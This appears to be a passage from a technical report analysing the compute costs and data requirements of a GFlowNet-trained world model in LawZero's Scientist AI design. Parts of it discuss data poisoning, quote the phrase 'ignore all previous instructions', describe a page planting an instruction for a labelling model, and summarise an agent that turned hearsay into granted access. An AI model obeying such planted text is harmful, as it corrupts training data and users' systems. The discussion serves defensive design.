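Old samples can also make results worse. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model to write summaries and measured its win rate with a separate scoring model. The win rate was 0.82 when 50% of the samples came from the most recent batch, 0.80 at 60%, and 0.67 at 40%. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also run asynchronously. In *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) matched the results of a standard synchronous method at 2.6 times the speed, using samples up to 30 versions old. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on samples 50 updates old, which was too old for the standard method it used as a comparison.

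### The first language-model experiments

Hu and colleagues applied GFlowNets to language models in October 2023, starting from existing models with up to 6 billion parameters. The latent variable was a short piece of text between a question and its answer, and the score was the probability the original model assigned to the whole sequence.

The simplest test was to have a model generate random whole numbers between 0 and 100. The original model produced some numbers far more often than others. Training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, made it produce valid numbers but left them unevenly distributed, because every valid number earned the same reward and spreading them evenly earned nothing extra. The divergence from a uniform distribution was 3.37 for the original model and about 0.0001 after GFlowNet training.

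In a second test, the model wrote the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story, and GPT-4 rated the coherence of the completed stories out of 5. They scored 3.4 when the model had GFlowNet training on 900 stories and 2.7 when it had supervised training on the same stories. The original stories scored 4.3.

The other two main tests measured accuracy. In one, the model wrote a reason of at most five tokens and then classified a sentence from a film review as objective or subjective. In the other, it solved addition and subtraction problems with a calculator that accepted two numbers at a time. The arithmetic training set had 1,000 problems with answers and 50 worked solutions.

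| Test | GFlowNet | Supervised training | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 10 labelled examples | 71.4% | 64.3% | not tested |
| Reviews, 20 labelled examples | 81.1% | 69.1% | not tested |
| Reviews, 50 labelled examples | 87.7% | 89.7% | not tested |
| Arithmetic with three numbers | 95.2% | 72.1% | 30.6% |
| Arithmetic with four numbers | 75.4% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| Arithmetic with five numbers, more than in training | 40.7% | 12.8% | 5.6% |

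The GFlowNet's advantage on reviews disappeared at 50 labelled examples, so the method seems most useful when labels are very scarce. It also used far more computing per example, sampling 64 reasons for each review. On the reference passage with a fixed generator, 64 explanations would take 44 times as much computing as plain training.

Hu and colleagues used a variant of trajectory balance that applies the same condition to every stretch of the explanation, so it needs a score for every partial explanation. Computing these scores takes little computing when the text to explain is a single word such as "subjective". For the reference passage, the generator would have to process all 500 tokens again after each of the explanation's 100 tokens. With eight explanations, scoring alone would take about 270 times as much computing as plain training, so a model of long passages needs the simpler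 trajectory balance loss.

### Larger models and longer texts

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used trajectory balance to train models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics, with eight sampled solutions per problem. With this training, the larger model averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks, against 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same problem. The smaller model averaged 35.6%, against 32.0% with PPO and 32.5% with GRPO. GPT-4o-mini rated the solutions almost twice as diverse as those from PPO.

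Solutions of up to 8,000 tokens made the gradients explode, because the log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens. Zhu and colleagues therefore divided this sum by the number of tokens. They also reweighted samples that came from a slightly older version of the network, and without this correction the smaller model's average fell from 35.6% to 26.7%. The correction matters because a short training run on a large model never reaches the minimum of the trajectory balance loss. In theory, that minimum does not depend on where the samples come from, so a run that reached it should not need the correction.

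A second difficulty was estimating Z. FlowRL trained a small extra network to predict log Z for each problem. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced that network's output with random noise, and average accuracy went from 35.6% to 36.2%. The network learned nothing useful in a few hundred updates, and Liu and colleagues say it caused the gradient explosions they found in 55 of 421 training steps. Their method, like that of Bartoldson and colleagues, estimates log Z by averaging log w over the samples for the same problem. It stably trained models of up to 235 billion parameters, including some on which FlowRL failed to converge. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with it reached a rating of 2048 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, 144 points above FlowRL.

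GFlowNet training therefore works at the scale of the reference model and beyond, but these runs provide little evidence about whether it samples from the right distribution. Dividing by length changes the target distribution. If all solutions have L tokens and the original model assigns two of them equal probability, a solution that should be twice as probable as the other becomes 2^L times as probable at the minimum of the new loss. Liu and colleagues, who also divide by length, consider the effect mild when lengths are similar. That may be true for mathematics problems, where any correct solution will do. But the world model is meant to provide accurate probabilities, and dividing by length would turn a 60% explanation into a near-certainty. Explanations of 100 tokens may be short enough to train without this change, but nobody has tested that on a model of this size.

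### How much it differs from variational training

*GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) proves that generative flow network training and variational training coincide when a network trains on its own current samples. The average gradient of the trajectory balance loss is then twice the gradient of the divergence between q and the posterior, which variational training minimizes.

In the earlier example, four explanations had log-weights of −1,000, −1,003, −998 and −1,007. Their average, −1,002, is the estimate of log Z, and the log-weights differ from it by +2, −1, +4 and −5. These differences are exactly three quarters of the multipliers from the leave-one-out baseline (+2.7, −1.3, +5.3 and −6.7). Both methods therefore push the network in the same direction, and changing the learning rate removes the remaining difference.

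Generative flow network training differs from variational training when the explanations come from a source other than the inference network. In the bridge example, variational training could not correct an inference network that always answers "safe". Suppose the network gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.001 and estimates Z at 0.45, the joint probability of a safe bridge and the report. If the program inserts "unsafe" as a training example, its score is 0.03 and the loss is (log 0.45 + log 0.001 − log 0.03)², or about 17.6. Training then sharply raises the probability of "unsafe". Variational training can also use inserted examples, but it has to reweight them by how likely the network was to produce them, so an example the network almost never produces has almost no influence on average, or makes the gradient very noisy.

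Whitammer and colleagues compared the methods on a grid of 128 by 128 squares with high scores near its four corners. Trajectory balance found all four regions and matched their scores closely. It learned much faster when training favored longer walks across the grid. Variational training with the divergence reversed, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, found all four regions sooner but matched their scores less accurately.

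In principle, trajectory balance needs only one explanation per passage if the network learns log Z separately. Experience with FlowRL suggests that large models should instead estimate log Z from several samples. Published systems have also used more samples than variational training strictly requires.

| Explanations per passage | Cost multiple, fixed generator | Cost multiple, both networks learning |
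|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 8, as in FlowRL | 6.7 | 13.1 |
| 20, as in Bartoldson and colleagues' mathematics runs | 14.7 | 30.7 |
| 64, as in Hu and colleagues' review test | 44.0 | 95.2 |

These systems drew more samples partly because most attempts at their problems fail. A generator might need fewer samples if nearly all of its explanations help a little.

### Missing explanations and misleading scores

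A GFlowNet can also miss explanations. Suppose the network in the train example always outputs "engine fault" and estimates Z at 6 instead of 10. The loss on every sample it draws is (log 6 + log 1 − log 6)², which is zero, so training stops with two of the three explanations missing. If the network misses only "snow", its estimate of log Z is too low by 0.11, which is too small to notice when a passage's log-probability is around −1,000.

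Long explanations make this more likely. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) gives the example of a chain of steps with a high score at the far end, where the network decides at each step whether to stop. Training on the network's own samples failed to converge in a reasonable time. A network that starts out equally likely to stop or continue reaches the end of a 30-step chain about once in a billion attempts. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) similarly derives that the number of samples needed depends on how well they cover the explanations that are probable under the target.

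Good examples at the start of training can help. Hu and colleagues placed their 50 worked arithmetic solutions in the store of samples before training. Without them, accuracy on problems with three numbers fell from 95.2% to 22.6%. A developer of a world model would need similar examples for ordinary text, such as explanations written by people or by a stronger model. LawZero's design has a partial advantage because its explanations consist of yes-or-no statements. Once the Explainer has proposed "The bridge is safe", a program can easily insert the opposite truth value as a training example, but it cannot do this for statements the Explainer never proposes.

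The score itself may be misleading. For the problem 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, the model that supplied the scores gave the correct working a log-score of −11.72 and a repetition of the problem −2.39. PPO learned to produce the repetition. Hu and colleagues credit the GFlowNet's better results to matching the whole distribution of scores. But a network that matched these two scores exactly would write the repetition about 11,000 times as often as the correct working. The GFlowNet's high accuracy suggests that it stayed close to the worked solutions and never fully learned its target, so better optimization might have made it less accurate.

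In the review test, the two most common reasons given for calling a sentence subjective were that it was "about a movie review" and "about the movie experience". Neither shows that a sentence is subjective, but both made that answer more probable under the scoring model.

The training loss is a poor indicator of these problems, because a low average loss on sampled explanations does not measure the error on explanations that were never sampled. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis on the method, derives bounds on the sampling error, but they depend on the largest error for any possible object and are often impractical. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) notes that the known links between the balance conditions and the samples do not by themselves establish accuracy.

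### Checking the network against exact answers

On a small enough problem, a program can list every explanation and calculate the exact posterior. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) did this for causal graphs, in which arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Five variables allow 29,281 graphs without cycles. The researchers generated 100 observations from a random graph, trained a GFlowNet to build graphs one arrow at a time, and compared its samples with the exact posterior. Across 20 such problems, the GFlowNet's probabilities for individual arrows and for longer paths closely followed the exact ones.

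Whitammer and colleagues compared training methods on the same kind of problem by measuring the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the exact posterior, which is zero for a perfect match.

| Training method, five variables | Divergence from the exact posterior |
|---|---|
| Trajectory balance with exploratory samples | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance on the network's own samples | 0.277 |
| Variational training on the network's own samples | 0.306 |
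| Variational training with reweighted exploratory samples | 0.656 |

The second and third results are within each other's margin of error, as the theory predicts. Almost all of the GFlowNet's advantage came from exploratory samples. Developers therefore have a strong reason to choose a GFlowNet if they can supply varied explanations from elsewhere, but little reason if they train only on the network's own explanations.

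Accuracy was harder to achieve on real data. Deleu and colleagues trained a GFlowNet on 5,400 measurements of 11 proteins and tested how well it ranked the arrows of an accepted graph above other possible arrows. On this test, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The GFlowNet scored 0.700, better than the 0.665 of a Markov chain Monte Carlo method but well below the 0.816 other researchers had calculated from the exact posterior. On a smaller set of protein data, a variational method produced only two different graphs in 1,000 samples, while the GFlowNet produced a wide variety.

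Deleu and colleagues also found that training became harder with more data. More data concentrates the posterior on a few graphs, so adding one arrow can change the score greatly. Long passages may cause the same difficulty, since a single wrong statement in an explanation can lower the probability of many sentences.

A similar check is possible for text. A tester could fix ten yes-or-no statements about each passage, score all 1,024 combinations of truth values with the generator, and compare the results with the network's samples. For 1,000 passages, this takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or 0.1% of the reference run. Twenty statements would take about a thousand times as many, roughly as many as the whole run. Because the test compares the network with the generator's own probabilities, a network could pass and still repeat every mistake the generator makes about bridges.

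## Labelling who said what across a training corpus

The computing budgets so far leave out preparing the text. Scientist AI's Predictor trains only on contextualized records, so a program must first work out who said what across the whole corpus. This can take anywhere from almost no computing to two-thirds as much as the reference run, depending on how detailed the records are. The labels may offset some of that computing by shortening training, since even plain next-token models learn faster from text with source labels.

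### What contextualization has to produce

Contextualization records most ordinary text as communication acts and treats only measurements, program outputs and proven statements as observed facts. Bengio and colleagues require each communication act to be labelled with its source, venue and time.

The boundary between communication acts and factual statements is not settled. In his 2025 talk, Bengio counted even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. But LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, although nobody measured it directly or proved it as a theorem. A labelling program needs a rule for such cases, but the 2026 paper does not specify the algorithm.

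Suppose an imaginary newspaper, the Herald, printed this paragraph on Wednesday, March 4, 2026: "The Mill Street bridge will reopen on Monday. A city spokesperson said on Tuesday that the contractor had told the council, 'The bridge is safe.'" A contextualized version might look like this:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The Herald reported on March 4, 2026 that the Mill Street bridge would reopen on March 9. | Observed communication act |
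| The Herald reported on March 4, 2026 that a city spokesperson said on March 3 that the contractor had told the council that the bridge was safe. | Observed communication act |
| The spokesperson said this on March 3. | Latent |
| The contractor told the council that the bridge was safe. | Latent |
| The bridge was safe. | Latent |

The program has to convert weekdays to dates, attribute the first sentence to the Herald, and record that the contractor's claim reached the Herald through the spokesperson. Only the Herald's own statements count as observed, because the Herald may have misquoted the spokesperson, who may have misunderstood the contractor.

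In the earlier bridge example, the probability that the bridge is safe is about 0.94 if the contractor said it was and 0.87 otherwise. If there is an 85% chance that the contractor said so, the probability that the bridge is safe is 0.85 × 0.94 + 0.15 × 0.87, or about 0.93. Losing track of the spokesperson therefore makes little difference here. But if the program drops all three speakers and records "The bridge is safe" as a factual observation, the probability becomes 1.

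Mistaking a claim for a fact does more damage than the reverse, and even a low error rate could produce many such mistakes. At 20 claims per passage, the reference run contains 8 billion claims. Suppose 1% of them are real factual observations and the program finds them all, but it also marks one in a thousand of the others as factual. The data marked as factual would then contain 80 million real observations and about 8 million unchecked claims, or about one unchecked claim in every eleven entries.

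### Three levels of labelling

| Level | Work | Operations | Share of the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | Keep the address stored with each page | Almost none | About 0% |
| Classifier with 1 billion parameters | Read every token | 4 × 10^20 | 3% |
| Rewriter with 10 billion parameters | Read every token and write as many new ones | 8 × 10^21 | 67% |

A web address gives the venue but usually not the author, and never the people quoted on the page. A classifier can label the type of page or mark the words that name a source. Only the rewriter produces full records like those in the Herald example. With one explanation per passage, it would raise the computing needed for the basic variational design from 2.8 to about 3.5 times that of next-token prediction.

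A labelling model with M parameters takes 2MD operations to read a corpus of D tokens. Training a model with N parameters on that corpus takes 6ND, so labelling adds a share of M/3N. Rewriting the corpus at the same length takes twice as many operations as reading it. A 10-billion-parameter rewriter would therefore add about 7% to the computing needed to train a 100-billion-parameter model, and about 0.7% for a trillion-parameter model. The multiples for variational training do not shrink this way if the inference network grows with the generator.

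Developers can also reuse labels, so the rewriter's 67% falls to about 7% per run when spread over ten training runs. But a developer who later builds a better labelling program may have to relabel the corpus.

Longer records increase the computing needed for every training run. If each of the 20 claims in the reference passage includes 20 tokens of source, venue and date, the passage grows from 500 tokens to 900. Writing the records then takes 93% as much computing as plain training on the original passage, and each training run on them takes 80% more than a run on the original. Putting the shared details in one 20-token header for the whole passage would add only 4% to the training computation. A developer would therefore want to state the outlet and date once and repeat only the speakers' names.

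### A corpus of 24 trillion labelled tokens

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, provides a check on how much computing the classifier needs. The company labelled 23.6 billion web pages containing 24 trillion tokens, 120 times as much text as the reference run uses. A model with 0.5 billion parameters assigned each page labels in 12 categories, including subject, page type and quality. The job took about 90,000 chip-hours, or roughly a week on 512 AMD chips.

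If the model read every page in full, the rule gives 2.4 × 10^22 operations, about twice the reference run. At that total, each chip averaged about 7 × 10^13 operations per second, less than a tenth of the rate assumed for the machine in the reference run. Labelling can therefore account for a larger share of machine time than of operations.

Generating text took much of the labelling time. When both models wrote answers averaging 791 tokens, the small model was only 3.6 times as fast as a 32-billion-parameter model. Cutting the small model's answers to 51 tokens made it another ten times as fast. The company found that a version with a classification head, which outputs labels without writing any text, would be 2.7 times as fast as the short-answer version. A program that rewrites whole pages would get none of these time savings.

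For a corpus the size of the reference run, preparing the small model can take more computing than using it. The 32-billion-parameter model first labelled 104.6 million pages as training examples, which took at least 20,000 chip-hours at its measured speed. Running the trained small model on 200 billion tokens would take only about 750 chip-hours. Tests showed that 12 billion tokens of examples would have worked almost as well as the 82 billion used, but the larger model would still need about 2,300 chip-hours to label them.

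The company measured accuracy with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On random pages, the small model averaged 0.71 against labels from two leading language models, compared with 0.74 for the larger model. No human checked these reference labels. Agreement was 0.88 on broad subjects, but only 0.27 on whether a program had introduced errors when extracting the text from the page.

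None of the 12 categories records who made a claim. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) describes a related project that adds context, including factual anchors, to training text because ordinary web text often leaves out when and where events took place. Identifying the speaker of each claim is harder than assigning the categories or adding this context.

### Finding the source of a claim

*FACTAPPEAL* (Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav, 2025) tested how well models can label who said what in news articles. Two annotators marked the factual claims in 3,226 sentences, the sources cited for them, and whether each source was an expert, a witness, an official or something else. The annotators agreed well on which words named a source, with a kappa of 0.88.

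The best model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 0.73 across 18 labels. F1 combines the share of marked words that are correct with the share of correct words that the model finds. The score was 0.84 for words naming a source and 0.85 for claims with a source, but only 0.54 to 0.71 for the type of source. As a rough guide, if 84% of sources and 85% of claims were right and the errors were independent, only 71% of records would have both right, whereas the design assumes that errors are rare.

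The annotations also do not link each source to its claim, so a model can score well without identifying who said what in a sentence with two speakers. In one sentence, the Associated Press quotes a missing crew member's brother, who had spoken to a television channel. The annotators marked both the brother and the news agency as sources, but did not record that the agency was quoting him. About 35% of sources had no name, like the spokesperson in the Herald example. If two articles quote "a senior official", the program has to determine whether they mean the same person, which affects whether the claims count as independent evidence.

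The results on computing are more encouraging. RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters that labels all the words of a sentence at once, scored 0.70 on average. A slightly larger model of the same kind matched Gemma's 0.84 on source words. By the counting rule, RoBERTa could process the reference corpus with 5 × 10^19 operations, or 0.4% of the run. Gemma, which copied out each sentence with tags added, would need at least 7.2 × 10^21, or 60%. Gemma would therefore use over 140 times as much computing to score three points higher. A small model could mark the speakers and claims, and ordinary code could assemble the records.

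Marking the original text is also safer than rewriting it. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes an AI agent that is told "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and stores the unqualified statement that Alice became an administrator. A later step gives Alice access she never had. Among the bad rewrites Kwon examined, 55% of those based on conversational hearsay had lost an attribution or hedge, compared with only 7% of those based on business email. In one labelled set, 27 of 29 bad rewrites had instead added something the source did not contain.

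Checking the rewrites afterwards would catch only some of these errors. On political news, a word list found 49% of attributions. In a smaller test on 200 sentences, a language model found 60% and the list found 45%. A list of negation words found 94% of negations, because English has far fewer ways to say "not" than to attribute a claim to someone else.

These errors are relevant to Bengio and colleagues' claim that contextualized data keep all the information in the raw text and only add to it. The claim is true if the records include the original words with labels attached, but a model that paraphrases the text may lose or change some of the information.

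### What labels do for a next-token model

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) found in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that labels can also help an ordinary language model. They put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. The model read the address but did not have to predict it. The last 10% used text without addresses, so that the model would also work without them.

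A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, against 55.7% for standard training. The standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. If the reference run could also use a third less text, it would save 4 × 10^21 operations, ten times what the 1-billion-parameter classifier needs and half of what the rewriter needs. Gao and colleagues trained only one model per setting, but they found gains at four model sizes and on three collections of web text. The saving appears only in the test scores. The addresses did not improve the model's prediction of ordinary text, where its perplexity was 13.3, against 13.2 for standard training.

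Gao and colleagues trace the idea to CTRL, a 2019 model by Keskar and colleagues whose training documents began with a code for their source or type. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa and colleagues put an identifier after each document so that researchers could trace a model's knowledge to the documents it came from. The same year, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed made-up biographies with unrelated text and found that a special token in front of the biographies helped the model memorize them. They suggested that web addresses might similarly help a model recognize good sources, but they tested only two artificial sources.

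Gao and colleagues tested what the model gains from an address. Replacing each address with a random string gave the same average of 56.7%, so the addresses only need to show which documents come from the same source. The model can then learn what each source is like from the texts. Keeping only endings such as "org" reduced the average to 56.2%. Short topic labels from a model with 8 billion parameters gave 56.6%, but writing them took about 1,500 chip-hours, roughly as much as training the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

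*Beyond URLs* (2025) reports a similar gain, with 60 billion labelled tokens matching 100 billion unlabelled ones. Only fine-grained labels helped, and combining two useful types helped no more than using either alone. A developer who already keeps web addresses may therefore save little more training text by adding detailed records of who said what. Using such records also makes it important to compare Scientist AI with a next-token model that has the same labels.

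The trained model associates sources with better or worse answers. Gao and colleagues tested it on CommonsenseQA without worked examples. When they put the address of a trivia site before the questions, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 60.9%. With the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content, it was 53.6%. But the model may only be imitating a trivia site when the prompt looks like one, and Scientist AI is supposed to avoid that kind of imitation.

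Models can also come to depend on labels. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the average score on questions without addresses fell to 50.3% when training left out the final phase of unlabelled text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial text generated by known grammars, so the researchers knew its hidden structure. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring that structure from short prompts but caught up on longer ones, probably because the labels supplied information that the models would otherwise have learned to infer. Similarly, a world model's Predictor may get too little practice at judging anonymous text if it is nearly always given the author and date during training. Hiding the labels on some records might help.

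None of these experiments tests whether a label can stop a model from believing a claim, but *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) comes closer. Researchers trained a model on about 500,000 documents that treated false facts as true, such as the disappearance of Jupiter's Great Red Spot, and put a tag stating the false fact in front of each document. They compared three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the network. At all three, the model came to believe a fact when its tag was present. Without the tag, belief stayed at its original level at the lowest rate, but the model still believed the fact at the two higher rates.

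Scientist AI's labels differ in that they name a speaker without asserting the claim, and its training objective treats the claim's truth as a separate variable. Both differences may help. But the experiment shows that even a label attached to every document can fail to stop a model from learning a false claim as true, and that whether it fails can depend on an ordinary training setting.

### Missing authors, irony, copies and attacks

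When a page names no author, the program may have to treat the whole site as the source. Suppose half the users of a forum are right 90% of the time and the other half 60%, so the forum as a whole is right 75% of the time. If a claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, a post from a careful user should raise that to 0.9, but without the user's name the model can only raise it to 0.75. A post from a careless user will also raise it to 0.75, when it should only reach 0.6.

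Wrong dates can lead the model to incorrect causal explanations. Bengio and colleagues restrict the model to explanations in which causes do not come after their effects. If a website republishes a 2019 article in 2026 and the program records the later date, the model cannot treat the article as the source of the stories that copied it in 2021, and may count those stories as independent evidence.

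If five sites publish the same unsigned text, the program can correctly record five communication acts, but the model still has to infer that they share one origin, as in the earlier example of Obama's nationality. Removing duplicates before labelling avoids this problem in the easiest cases, but it may miss paraphrases, and it discards the information that several outlets repeated the text.

Labelling irony requires a judgment about what the author meant. If someone writes "Wonderful news, the bridge is safe until the next inspection", the program can record the words without marking them as a claim that the bridge is safe. If it marks them as a sincere claim, the design's rule requires "The bridge is safe" to be among the explanations, and the model may then rate a sarcastic but well-informed author as unreliable. Ordinary quotations require a similar judgment. Mor-Lan and colleagues give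 the example of an article that quotes Elon Musk as saying that Starship will one day land on Mars. They treat this as a report of what Musk said, because the article does not use his words as evidence for a fact.

When records may be mistaken, Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to become less certain or withhold its answer. Deliberate attacks are harder to handle. After Bengio's 2025 talk, an audience member asked how the design would handle people who poison the training data once they know how it works. Bengio answered that developers must secure the process and make sure a page attributed to a site came from it. He added that many poisoning attacks work because current models confuse data with instructions, which the new format would keep apart.

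LawZero similarly argues that the finished system would treat "ignore all previous instructions" merely as words that someone wrote, though LawZero says this needs more study. But this protection depends on the text already being labelled. If an ordinary language model does the labelling, it has to read the raw page, which might contain an instruction to record a false claim as a verified measurement.

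Developers could block this attack with almost no extra computing by using ordinary code to decide which records count as factual. The code would accept as factual only files from approved sources, such as a database of measurements or the output of a proof checker, and would label everything from the open web as a communication act, whatever it contained. An attacker could still publish a false claim under many names, and every record that the claim was made would be accurate. Bengio and colleagues believe it would be difficult to steer the Predictor by selecting data in this way, but they leave such attacks outside their analysis.

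## Obtaining statements known to be true

Source labels record who made each statement, but not whether it is true. From labelled text alone, a model can learn that two authors usually agree, or that a third contradicts everyone else. To learn which authors are reliable, it also needs assumptions about people or some statements that someone has verified by other means. Verified statements are plentiful and easy to get in some subjects and almost impossible to get in others.

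### Why source labels leave truth undetermined

The earlier example took as known that source A is right 90% of the time and source B 60%. A says X is true, B says X is false, and the probability of X is 0.857. A model that has to learn the two percentages from text faces an ambiguity. If we take any explanation of the text, swap true and false for every claim, and replace each source's reliability r with 1 − r, every statement in the text is exactly as probable as before. In the example, A is now right 10% of the time and B 40%. The probability of the two statements is then 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 if X is true and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if X is false, so the probability of X is 0.06 / 0.42, or 0.143.

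If the prior treats true and false claims alike, and reliable and unreliable sources alike, it favors neither explanation. More text doesn't help, because both explanations fit it equally well. The model should average them, which gives X a probability of 0.5.

A verified fact can make one explanation more likely than the other. If someone confirms a claim Y that A had said was true, the ordinary explanation becomes nine times as likely as the flipped one, because A had a 0.9 probability of being right about Y under the ordinary explanation and 0.1 under the flipped one. The probability of X then rises to 0.79, and two more such facts raise it to 0.856. One fact is enough if many sources discussed it. With ten independent sources that are each right 90% of the time, nine correct answers and one wrong one favor the ordinary explanation by 9^8, or about 43 million, to one.

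A verified fact helps only with sources connected to it. If the people who write about bridges and the people who write about medieval history never discuss the same claims, the model could flip one group and not the other. Checking a claim about a bridge would then not help determine which historians to trust. Two hundred unconnected groups would need at least two hundred verified facts.

Researchers run into the same ambiguity when they look for truth inside trained language models. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested two methods that search a network's internal activity for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. "True" and "false" are interchangeable in such a search, so the researchers needed labelled examples to tell which end of the direction was which.

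A designer can break the tie without verified facts by assuming that most sources are usually right, much as Zhao and colleagues assumed that websites seldom list false facts. This takes no extra work, but it gives the wrong answer wherever most sources are wrong. Logic can also help, because an "and" statement is true only if both its parts are true. Suppose the bridge is safe and the road is closed, so that "the bridge is safe and the road is open" is false. Swapping all the labels would make this combined statement true but "the bridge is safe" false, which is a contradiction. LawZero's design builds its queries from "not" and "and" and penalizes inconsistent probabilities, so it might avoid swapped labels with very few verified facts. Neither logic nor most verified facts would rule out a subtler error.

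### When "true" comes to mean "what people would say"

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera and takes the diamond, an accurate prediction of the faked picture must account for the tampering, so the network contains information about the theft. The developers then train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can supply correct answers only for cases simple enough for people to judge.

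Two reporters fit this training data. The direct translator reports what the predictor has inferred about the diamond, while the human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Both answer every training question correctly. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too good for people to notice, which is when the answer matters most. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them.

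In a latent-variable world model, the variable named "the bridge is safe" could come to mean "informed people would say the bridge is safe". Requiring logical consistency does little to prevent this, because informed people mostly avoid contradicting themselves. Most verified facts don't help either, because they are true under both meanings, such as "The Earth orbits the Sun", one of LawZero's examples of a factual statement. Only facts that informed people get wrong can distinguish the two meanings. If these make up 1% of verified statements, a set of 10,000 contains only 100 of them.

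### What verified statements cost and which subjects they cover

If 1% of the 8 billion claims in the reference run were factual observations, as assumed in the previous section, there would be 80 million of them. The table gives rough prices for obtaining that many from the three kinds of source that Bengio and colleagues accept, and from two kinds of fact-checking, which they do not accept. The prices are based on the assumptions that a program runs for one second on an ordinary processor core (about 10^10 operations), that an automated fact-checker with 10 billion parameters reads 5,000 tokens of search results per claim, and that a person takes ten minutes per claim at C$30 an hour.

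| Supply | Price of 80 million statements | Subjects covered |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument readings | Little, if the readings already exist | Whatever a sensor can measure |
| Program outputs | 0.007% of the reference run | Computing, mathematics and simulations |
| Formal proofs | Little for checking, potentially a great deal for finding new proofs | Mathematics and the correctness of software |
| Automated fact-checking | 67% of the reference run | Most things people have written about |
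| Human fact-checking | C$400 million | Most things a person can look up |

Instrument readings are plentiful. A thousand weather stations that each record the temperature every ten minutes produce about 53 million readings a year, and ordinary code can turn each one into a sentence. But a reading shows only what the instrument displayed. It is safe to record that "the sensor on the Mill Street bridge read 41 millimeters at noon", but concluding that the bridge had moved 41 millimeters requires assuming that the sensor worked and nobody tampered with it.

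Programs can produce unlimited true statements, such as the result of multiplying two large numbers. People would get many of them wrong or be unable to judge them, so these statements help separate truth from opinion. But a simulation establishes only what follows from its assumptions. If an engineer's model of a bridge leaves out corrosion, running it correctly won't show whether the real bridge is safe.

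Computer-checked proofs used to be scarce because experts had to write them by hand, but AI has removed much of that limit. Axiom Math, an AI company, announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) that dozens of AI agents directed by its staff had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and the work exposed errors in it, most of them minor. Such errors could be useful training examples because they show where experts accepted a faulty step. However, a proof checker works on formal code, so someone still has to check that the theorem in the code matches the natural-language statement the model will learn from.

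In politics and history, vote counts, the dates of documents and satellite images can settle some questions, but no instrument can show why a government fell or whether a minister meant to mislead parliament. Bengio and colleagues classify people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the model can only infer how probable they are.

Fact-checkers cover these subjects, but by LawZero's definition, a fact-checker's verdict is another communication act. The system can learn that a particular organization is very reliable, but it can't treat the verdict as an observation of the world. The definition does let the designers give certain scientific statements factual status. If they did the same for fact-checkers' verdicts, they would be choosing which sources the model must treat as true.

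Automated fact-checking usually splits a text into claims, searches for evidence on each one and has a language model judge the results. It is much cheaper than human work, but it relies on what people have written. Suppose informed opinion is wrong about 1% of the 80 million statements, and the automated checker repeats the error on half of those. Its labels are then 99.5% correct overall. But only the 800,000 labels for statements where informed opinion is wrong can help separate truth from opinion, and half of those labels are wrong. A few thousand careful measurements of facts that people get wrong could be more useful than all 80 million labels.

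### LawZero's case that a few verified facts are enough

In his 2025 talk, Bengio acknowledged that verified facts would provide little training data. His solution is to require that the truth of a claim be among its explanations. According to *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025), latent variables increase the training signal for claims that are rarely or never observed. A text about medieval taxes therefore trains the Predictor to estimate whether statements about medieval taxes are true, even if the data contain no verified facts about them.

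This signal rewards estimates that help explain the text, so LawZero also needs a reason to expect the variable to keep its ordinary meaning. Bengio and colleagues call their reason semantic anchoring. Because a fact and the claims about it use the same words, the variable has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictory claims, measurements and logical consequences, from many authors and periods. A variable with a hidden second meaning would need a longer description and fit some of this evidence poorly.

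Another assumption is that facts will dominate the model's explanations. The state of the world usually causes people's beliefs, so a model that includes the facts should predict what people say better than one that omits them. Facts also constrain each other. Records can accurately show that two authors made contradictory claims, but at most one of those claims can be true.

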